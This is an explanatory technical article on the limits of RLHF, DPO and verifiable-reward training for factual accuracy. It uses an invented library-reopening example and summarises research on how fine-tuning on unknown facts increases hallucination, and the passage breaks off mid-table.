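# Limits of preference optimisation: missing evidence, factuality versus style, and distribution shift

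## How preference optimisation turns comparisons into training

Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers apply it once the model can write fluently and answer questions, and it accounts for much of the tone, length and layout of responses from today's chat assistants. The two most common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF trains a second model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods can make a model state falsehoods more or less often, depending on what information the comparisons contain.

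### From raw text to pairs of responses

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses, or *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

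In pretraining, the first stage, the model starts from random values and learns to predict the next token across a vast stock of documents. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The model picks up most of its knowledge of the world at this stage, but it does not yet answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a pretrained Llama model and to Tülu 3, which had also been through the later training stages. Both correctly named George W. Bush. The pretrained model then ran on through the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling legislation and a definition of the year 2009, while Tülu 3 added only the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

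Supervised fine-tuning then continues next-token prediction on prompts paired with good responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 13,000 prompts for this. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed starting point for preference training.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed on a pair about 73% of the time. Today the labeller is often another language model. Either way, each entry in the dataset contains a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other response $y_l$ (for "loser"). Some interfaces let labellers mark how strongly they prefer one response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers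 commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

### A library, a flood and three responses

In an invented example, a user asks what year a town library reopened after a flood. The only record, a council report, gives the year as 1987. The model can produce three responses. The plain one is "It reopened in 1987." The polished one is "After a painstaking restoration, the town's much-loved library welcomed readers back in the spring of 1985", but no source supports that date. The third is an abstention, "I don't have enough information to say."

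These responses differ in several respects that a labeller can easily confuse. *Truth* depends on when the library actually reopened. *Factual support* is narrower and depends on a stated body of evidence. The council report supports 1987 even if the clerk mistyped the year, in which case the plain answer would be supported but false. The polished answer could also be true by luck. *Helpfulness* is how well the response serves what the user wanted, and an honest abstention may score low on it despite containing no errors. *Style* covers whatever could change without altering the claims, such as length, formatting, fluency and assertiveness. "Painstaking" and "much-loved" are not purely style because they also make small claims, and real responses mix style and claims in the same way.

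Labelling schemes can record some qualities of an answer separately from raters' overall preference. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), raters saw each candidate answer as a claim with a quotation beneath it. They marked whether the answer was a plausible reply, then whether the quotation supported it, and then which answer they preferred. To count as support, the quotation had to be enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Raters who knew that an answer was false had to mark it unsupported whatever the quotation, so the support label also depends slightly on whether the answer is true.

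Evidence about the library could be in four places: the model's weights, if the pretraining text included the report; the prompt, if the user pasted the report in; a document that a search tool retrieves and adds to the prompt; or the labeller's own sources, if the labeller looked the report up before judging. In the notation above, the weights enter through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, while the prompt and any retrieved documents are part of $x$. The labeller's sources have no symbol and affect training only by influencing which response becomes $y_w$.

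### Fitting scores to choices

To turn choices into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

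Here $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

Suppose 80% of labellers pick the polished library answer over the plain one, and 80% pick the plain one over the abstention. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. If the abstention scores 0, the plain answer scores 1.39 and the polished one 2.77. The formula then predicts that the polished answer would beat the abstention 94% of the time, even though no one compared the two. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. No particular score therefore marks a response as true, or even as acceptable.

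A *reward model* learns such scores for responses in general. Developers usually take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust it to minimise the average over the dataset of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This quantity is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is wrong.

The Bradley-Terry assumption can fail even when every labeller is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three labellers each have a consistent ranking of three answers. Two labellers prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can match this cycle of majority preferences. In practice, developers accept the approximation.

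### Training against the scores

With a reward model in hand, the next step is to find a policy that earns high rewards without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from a set $D$ and responses from the policy itself. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that were rare under the reference policy. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. The penalty keeps some variety in the responses and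 keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing through by $\beta$ turns the objective into a distance between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, and the distance vanishes only when the two are equal. That distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

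The solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gives the plain library answer half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With the scores above, the solution is as follows.

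| Response | Reference policy | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, supported | 50% | 44% | 32% | 11% |
| Polished, unsupported | 25% | 44% | 64% | 89% |
| Abstention | 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.3% |

A model that mostly gave the supported year now mostly gives the unsupported one, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model makes this worse. The optimiser has correctly fitted the preference labels, and the year 1987 does not appear in its calculation.

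$Z(x)$ is easy to compute for three responses, but summing over every string a language model could write is infeasible. RLHF therefore approaches the solution by trial. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

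### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round the trial and error by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy and the reference policy alone:

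$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big), \qquad \ell(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the labelled pairs. The log-ratio $\ell(y_w)$ measures how much more likely the winner has become since training began, and $\ell(y_l)$ does the same for the loser. The loss falls as $\ell(y_w)$ increases relative to $\ell(y_l)$. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the current policy still ranks the wrong way round.

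The two routes agree in the library example. At $\beta = 1$, the polished answer's probability rose from 25% to 64%, a factor of 2.56, and the plain answer's fell from 50% to 32%, a factor of 0.64. The logarithms of those factors differ by 1.39, and $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.8, the share of labellers who chose the polished answer. DPO fits the same scores to the same choices without a separate reward model.

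### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

The agreement between DPO and RLHF holds in theory, for the exact solution, but in practice the two methods train on different text. Basic DPO is *offline*, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of pairs without generating new responses. RLHF is *online*, because the policy keeps generating new responses during training and receives scores for them.

Zeng and colleagues relay a small example of how offline training can go wrong. A reference policy splits its responses evenly between two answers and never gives a third, and the only label prefers the first answer to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability drops to zero, even if some of the freed probability goes to the third answer, which the data don't cover. The RLHF solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so the third answer's probability stays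 at zero.

A reward model that scores new responses still relies on comparisons that people made earlier, between older responses. New judgements require someone to label the new responses. The InstructGPT recipe allowed for this by collecting comparisons of the current best policy's responses, then using them to train a new reward model and a new policy, though most of its comparisons came from the supervised models. Online versions of DPO do something similar by sampling responses from the current model and labelling them during training. Some developers instead take both responses in each pair from other models. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size.

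It is not fully settled whether PPO or DPO works better. In one comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 judged the PPO-trained model better in 42% of cases and the DPO-trained model better in 30%, with the rest ties. That is a real gap, but it measures the judge's preference rather than accuracy. Lambert puts DPO slightly behind across several studies and thinks the data matter far more than the algorithm.

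### A choice without its reason

Four labellers gave the label "polished answer preferred" for different reasons. One half-remembered the year 1985. Another didn't know the year but took the detail about spring as a sign of research. A third doubted the date but found the plain answer curt, and a fourth was tired and picked the longer text. All four choices produce the same triple, the same term in the loss and the same update, which makes the whole response more likely, including both the date and the adjectives. The label would have been no more informative if they had all chosen the plain answer, since they might have checked the council report or just liked short sentences.

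As Lambert points out, the preferred response is only better than the alternatives shown, and every response in a comparison may be wrong. Instructions can change which qualities labellers prioritise. The InstructGPT team chose to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also had labellers record invented content in a separate yes-or-no field, alongside a seven-point rating of overall quality. The reward-model loss uses only which response won, not these two entries.

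This procedure has three limits as a way to improve factual accuracy. Comparisons cannot supply evidence that the model, the prompt and the labeller all lack. They cannot separate factual support from style unless someone designs the labels to do so. They also become a less reliable guide as responses or prompts differ more from those the labellers judged.

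## Why comparisons cannot supply a missing fact

Suppose nobody digitised the council report on the library. The pretraining text did not include it, the user has no copy to paste into the prompt, and none of the labellers has seen it. A developer can still collect comparisons between answers that give different years and train on them with RLHF or DPO. However many comparisons the developer collects, they will not make the model reliably answer 1987, because the material that training draws on does not contain the year.

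### Ten equally likely years

A trained model answers from its prompt $x$ and its weights $w$. Suppose that, given everything in both, the library could equally well have reopened in any of the ten years from 1981 to 1990. The model's chance of naming the right year is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, w) \;\le\; \max_{y}\, p(y \mid x, w)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of answering with year $y$, and $p(y \mid x, w)$ is the probability that $y$ is the true year. The sum is an average of the $p$ values, weighted by $\pi$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. All ten are 0.1, so the model has a 10% chance of being right whether it always answers 1984 or picks a year at random. It may be right about this library, but over many such questions it will average one in ten.

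Training on other questions changes the weights, so it could raise this ceiling if it made some of the ten years more likely than others. A few comparisons might do this by providing evidence about the library. For example, if responses to another question mentioned that the county reopened all its flooded buildings within two years, a model that had stored the date of the flood could rule out most of the decade. Comparisons about photosynthesis or cover letters contain no such evidence. They can make the model sound more confident or teach it to decline to answer, but when it does name a year, its expected accuracy stays at 10%.

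### At most one bit per label

If a labeller does know the answer, her choices can pass it on to the model, but slowly. Each label has two possible values, so $k$ labels can form at most $2^k$ patterns. Singling out one of 1,024 equally likely answers therefore takes at least ten comparisons. The answer contains $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information, and each label carries at most one bit.

Ten comparisons are enough only if each one splits the remaining candidates in half, for example by setting "it is one of the first 512" against "it is one of the last 512". Real preference pairs usually set one specific answer against another. When both are wrong, the labeller has to choose on some other ground, and we can infer only that the answer she rejected is wrong. Eliminating 1,023 wrong answers this way can take 1,023 comparisons. Mistakes increase the number of comparisons needed. If she picks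 correctly only 80% of the time and her errors are random, each label carries at most 0.28 bits, so ten bits take at least 36 labels.

If a labeller doesn't know the answer to a question, her labels carry no information about which answer is correct. Even a million of them would only provide a very precise estimate of which wrong answers sound convincing.

This count covers only the label, but the responses in a pair also contain information. If a stronger model or a person with the report wrote the preferred response, it may include the year 1987. That fact comes from the writer, and the label only marks the response as the one to imitate. Developers who take preferred responses from a larger model, as Olmo 3's did, can import facts this way.

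### Reweighting a rare answer

The KL-regularised solution only reweights the reference policy, by factors proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, however large its reward. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that a language model's output layer gives every token some positive probability, so an exact zero rarely occurs unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. The practical limit is therefore the smallest reference probability that the reward can make up for.

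Let the correct answer have reference probability $c$, and let its reward exceed that of every other response by 1. After training to the exact solution, its probability is

$$\frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| Reference probability | β = 1 (factor 2.7) | β = 0.1 (factor 22,026) | β = 0.05 (factor 485 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a trillion | almost 0 | 0.000002% | 0.05% |
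| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that the reference model would give once in a million attempts becomes nearly certain at β = 0.05. The fact came from whoever set the reward, who had to know the year to make the reward one point higher for 1987 than for any other year. If 1985 got the extra point instead and started equally rare, the same formula would raise it to 99.8%.

The formula also applies when the labeller cannot tell the years apart. If all ten years earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. Wu and colleagues similarly prove that when correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones earn 0, training raises the total probability of the correct responses but leaves their proportions to one another unchanged.

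Reaching the exact solution is a further problem, because reinforcement learning obtains rewards only for responses that the policy samples. If the policy gives the right answer one time in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this failure for training with right-or-wrong rewards. When the model fails every attempt at a problem, it has no successful attempt to learn from, so the problems that would extend the model most provide the least signal. The paper adds a small number of worked solutions from a teacher model, which brings in information from outside. DPO does not have to sample the right answer, but only because somebody has already written it into a preference pair.

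### Why a reward model adds no information

Unlike DPO, RLHF uses a separate reward model and generates new responses during training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues from the data processing inequality that neither adds knowledge. Under this theorem of information theory, when a signal passes through a series of stages, no later stage can contain more information about the source than an earlier one did. A reward model can therefore lose information from the preference data but not add any, and the same is true of the new samples it scores.

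Swamy and colleagues apply the inequality to information about preferences, and it applies equally to the library. Write $Y$ for the true year, $D$ for the preference data (text and labels together) and $w_{\text{ref}}$ for the weights before preference training. Then

$$I(Y;\, \pi \mid w_{\text{ref}}, x) \;\le\; I(Y;\, D \mid w_{\text{ref}}, x)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another once the quantities after the bar are known. If the data reveal nothing about the year beyond what the weights and the prompt already contained, the right-hand side is zero, and the trained policy reveals nothing more either.

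The same paper proves that RLHF and direct training on the pairs arrive at the same policy under idealised conditions. Its main theorem makes strong assumptions. The reward models and the policies must be able to represent exactly the same functions, so that every available reward function equals the log-probability that some available policy gives to a response. Both optimisations must be exact, each with a unique solution. There is no reference policy, and a bonus for varied output replaces the KL penalty. Under these assumptions, reward modelling and direct training fit the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy whose log-probabilities match that function, which is the policy that direct training already found.

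A second version adds the reference policy back and shows that RLHF and DPO coincide, provided the model can represent the policies that solve the two fitting problems. Neither result depends on the number of pairs or on how well they cover the possible responses. The paper has a similar theorem for SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human demonstrations to its own samples. With a linear version of the loss, the average SPIN update is the same as the update in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, because the term for the model's own samples averages to zero. The SPIN theorem needs no assumption about which functions the model can represent.

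### Why online training still wins

Online training outperforms offline training in experiments, although the theorems predict that they should perform equally. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, to summarise forum posts. They used DPO throughout, with the same starting model and the same human preference pairs, so that offline and online training differed only in the responses they trained on. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online models' summaries. When the team varied the amount of preference data, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points.

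Extra computation does not seem to explain this. A second pass over the offline pairs left the gap in place, and nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online sampling barely improved the results. The team's favoured explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that learning to recognise a good response can be easier than learning to write one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging summaries from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the policies that are optimal for some simple rule. DPO has to learn the policy directly, and searches a much larger set of policies with the same data.

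On this account, online training makes better use of the information in the comparisons, and its advantage should disappear with unlimited data. The team found some support for the premise that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking out its best summaries as reward models of the policy's size.

They then tested two tasks on which the advantage should vanish. The first was summarising a post in two words, where writing is hardly harder than judging, and online training gained about one point at most. For the second, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. Computing that score requires the reference summary for each post, and anyone who has it could copy it out, so checking is no easier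 than writing. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

An arbitrary fact resembles the ROUGE-L task. Nothing about the sentence "It reopened in 1987" makes it look better than the same sentence with 1985. To tell which is correct, a checker needs a record of when the library reopened, and with that record it could have answered the question itself. This is only an analogy, because the experiments involved summaries and small models. The researchers also claim only that, of the explanations they considered, theirs had the least evidence against it.

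### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Developers do not need preference labels when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response 1 point if its final answer matches a key or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Models trained this way solve many more problems on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether they have gained abilities that the original model lacked. If they have, the claim that training only redistributes probability looks too strong.

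In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue the sceptical case using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With one attempt, this measures reliability, and with hundreds it roughly measures how many problems a model can solve at all. RLVR-trained models beat their base models when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

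Some successes could be lucky guesses when a model makes so many attempts, so the team read the model's reasoning. On one benchmark of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, each in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. This fits the information argument, because the solutions came from outside the model being trained.

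Wu and colleagues compared base and trained models question by question, with up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem. After RLVR, one 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, could solve 48 questions that its base model had never solved within the same budget, but could no longer solve 175 that the base model could. Losses outnumbered gains for every model in the study, although only by a handful of questions for the larger ones. Training typically improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, for example, an earlier ProRL model succeeded on its first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the base model, yet both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected competition problems that open base models were unlikely to solve in 1,024 attempts. The RLVR-trained models tested on them did not substantially expand the range of problems that could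 be solved.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the clearest result on the other side. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in a family called Manufactoria-HAS, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 training puzzles, it solved the whole family, with 100 puzzles held out for testing. Wu and colleagues used a much finer test than 128 attempts, but a rise from 0% to 100% is hard to explain as better sampling of answers the model already produced.

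Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found a different kind of growth in a model that could search a small collection of documents. They tested it on questions that needed two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. Given 64 attempts at each question, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 and the base model solved 77. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, so the difference could easily be chance. On mathematics without search, which the training had not covered, both solved 84. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems was stronger. Fine-tuning lowered the total on the two-search questions to 73, and the reinforcement-learning model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model did not, while the reverse was true of only one.

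Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a success rate of zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of about 1 in 2,700, so a "new" ability may be an old one that was very rare. Long solutions can be rare because the model has to get every step right. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that, on the tasks where they did see expansion, training made the model better at combining partly reliable skills.

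In some cases, reinforcement learning can probably do more than make existing successes more frequent, though many of the recipes tested so far do little else. The tests mostly used open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs at frontier companies.

### Answers that follow from the question

The information argument holds even if the optimists are right about reasoning. Suppose the user writes in the prompt that the flood closed the library in March 1985 and that repairs took two years and a month. The prompt now determines the answer, April 1987. In the inequality for the ten equally likely years, $p(y \mid x, w)$ is 1 for the right year, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100% before any training begins. A model that gets the sum wrong has miscalculated, and practice on other sums can fix that. Mathematics and puzzles are of this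 type. A sudoku grid with enough numbers filled in has only one solution, and a model needs no fact from outside the grid to find it.

Without those details in the prompt, about 3.3 bits of information are missing ($\log_2 10$), and longer reasoning will not supply them. RLVR could still teach the model that the year is 1987. The model would guess it after about ten tries, and the reward would reinforce the guess because it matched the checker's answer key, which is where the fact would come from. Training on a thousand such questions could teach a thousand dates, but the model would still start with a 10% chance of guessing the date of the next town's library, unless the dates followed some pattern. Success on a thousand equations does help with the next one, because the same method applies.

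Wu and colleagues included 433 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, in their tests and used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Before RLVR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced at least one accepted answer in 2,048 attempts for 23.3% of the questions. After RLVR, this fell to 18.0%. The model could now answer three questions it had failed before, but it failed 26 that it had been able to answer. Neither version could answer 329 of the questions. Scores also fell by between 0.2 and 3 percentage points for the four larger models whose SimpleQA results the paper reports separately. The developers had trained these models for reasoning, so the results do not test what RLVR on factual questions would achieve. They do suggest that training a model to reason better does not also teach it new facts.

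On factual questions, pass@k can also make guessing look like knowledge. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over the library's ten possible years will name the right one at least once in 64 attempts 99.9% of the time. If training then makes it settle on a single year, its expected pass@64 falls to 10%, while its expected accuracy on a single attempt stays at 10%. Some of the losses on SimpleQA may therefore come from less varied guessing rather than lost knowledge.

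### Where preference training can still improve accuracy

The ceiling depends on everything the weights contain, which may be more than the model's usual answers reveal, so preference training can improve the recall of stored facts. Suppose a model gives 1987 with probability 40% and each of twelve other years with probability 5%, and that, over many questions, these percentages match how often such answers are true. Sampling from this distribution gives the right answer 19% of the time on average, while always choosing the most likely year gives it 40% of the time. Comparisons on entirely different questions could teach the model to favour its most likely answer, which would roughly double its accuracy here without any labels about the library. If the model instead gave ten years equal probability, favouring the most likely answer would not improve its accuracy.

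A model can also learn facts stated in the pairs. Suppose a labeller who has the council report marks "It reopened in 1987" as better than the same sentence with 1985. If training raises the probability of the preferred sentence, the model may well answer 1987 when the question comes up again. DPO doesn't guarantee this, because it can reduce its loss by making 1985 less likely while 1987 remains unlikely. Teaching facts this way is also laborious, because someone has to know each fact and write it into a pair. Training on facts that are new to the model can also have side effects on its other answers.

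Finally, preference training can teach a model to look things up, so the missing fact does not have to be in the weights. A search that finds the council report puts 1987 into the prompt, and the model's answer can then be as accurate as the report. Training only has to favour answers that come from good searches, and it can do so using questions about other towns. Zhai and colleagues traced most of their model's improvement to how it used the passages it retrieved, and much less to what it chose to search for. In their experiment, every question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the answer. Better use of retrieved text would not have helped if those two had been missing.

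## What happens when a model is trained on facts it does not know

Developers can put new facts into a model by fine-tuning it on answers from experts, larger models or search tools. However, a model that learns new facts during fine-tuning often starts to make mistakes on other facts it used to get right. Most of the evidence for this comes from supervised fine-tuning, with less from preference training.

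### Known and unknown examples

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To estimate what the model already knew, they first asked it each question using ten different prompts, and for each prompt collected its default answer (the most likely token at every step) and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They split the known facts into three grades, from those the model got right by default under every prompt to those it got right only in random samples.

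They then trained the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly. When accuracy on a validation set peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised all the examples and test accuracy had dropped. The drop was larger when more of the facts were unknown. With an even mix of known and unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

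A simple regression fitted these results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\, f_{\text{known}} - 8.3\, f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f_{\text{known}}$ is the fraction of the whole dataset made up of known examples the model has learned, and $f_{\text{unknown}}$ is the same for unknown examples. In an even mix, learning the known half adds about 3.7 points and learning the unknown half takes away about 4.2.

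When the team trained the model only on unknown facts, accuracy fell even on the facts the model had known best, from 95.6% at the validation peak to 55.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were absent from training. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in what it knew. They tested only one model and left open whether DPO would have the same effect.

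### Why new facts damage old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies so that they could control every fact the models saw. When they fine-tuned these models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the models recover but did not prevent the early drop. The models' attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way. The team therefore attributed the damage to the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table from names to facts. Their standard model had only 44 million parameters, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to large models.

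Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, returned to the Wikidata questions with open models and added a control run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 well-known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other facts it had already known well. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. In the control run, which left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96%, so the unknown facts caused the fall, rather than fine-tuning itself.

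The team's explanation is interference between similar names. Suppose the model represents each subject by a vector $k$ and each answer by a vector $u$, and scores an answer by how well it matches what the network has stored for that subject. Learning that a new subject has answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

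where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. Milan's answer changes only if "Greece" overtakes "Italy".

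To test whether forgetting depends on how closely new names resemble real ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented locations, some with names spliced together from real places and others with random codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, held-out accuracy fell by up to 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. With 10,000 facts, they also tried names in which codes replaced one or two fragments. The model forgot steadily more as the names looked more like real cities, with losses rising from 2.1 points to 10.3. The researchers think this is evidence against the idea that the model learns a habit of guessing, since the facts were equally unfamiliar in every version. It doesn't quite rule that out, because a model might learn to guess about things that look like cities but not about things that look like codes.

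Their remedy, *self-distillation*, adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. They trained for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on the full mix while penalising the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the new model's. The fall in held-out accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many of the new facts. The penalty resembles the KL term in RLHF, but it is computed on the text of the training examples rather than averaged over the policy's own responses. Updating only the attention layers also works when the model does not need to learn new facts. With that method, it learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the held-out ones.

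Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Held-out factual accuracy was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation. The self-distilled model also scored slightly higher for response quality.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes the supervised loss in a different way. It gives each sentence of a training response a risk score for how poorly supported it is, and penalises high confidence in factual tokens in risky sentences. The penalty applies only if the token would remain the model's first choice after the intended cut in its probability. A sentence with the maximum risk score therefore receives no penalty, because the intended cut would reduce its tokens' probabilities to zero and other tokens would become the first choice. Xu and colleagues report better average factual scores than ordinary fine-tuning,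 and a trade-off with general ability that depends on the weight of the penalty. The method can lower a model's confidence in 1985 without training it to prefer 1987.

All of these results come from supervised training, where the model learns to imitate unfamiliar answers. Preference training may have different effects because it also makes rejected responses less likely.

### Preference pairs with unfamiliar facts

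Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with DPO in *FLAME*. They trained Llama-2 7B to write short biographies, using examples written either by the model itself or by the same model with retrieved text in its prompt. The retrieved text made the examples more accurate but could add facts missing from the model's weights. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a biography into single claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports.

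| Training | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, with retrieved text in the prompt | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
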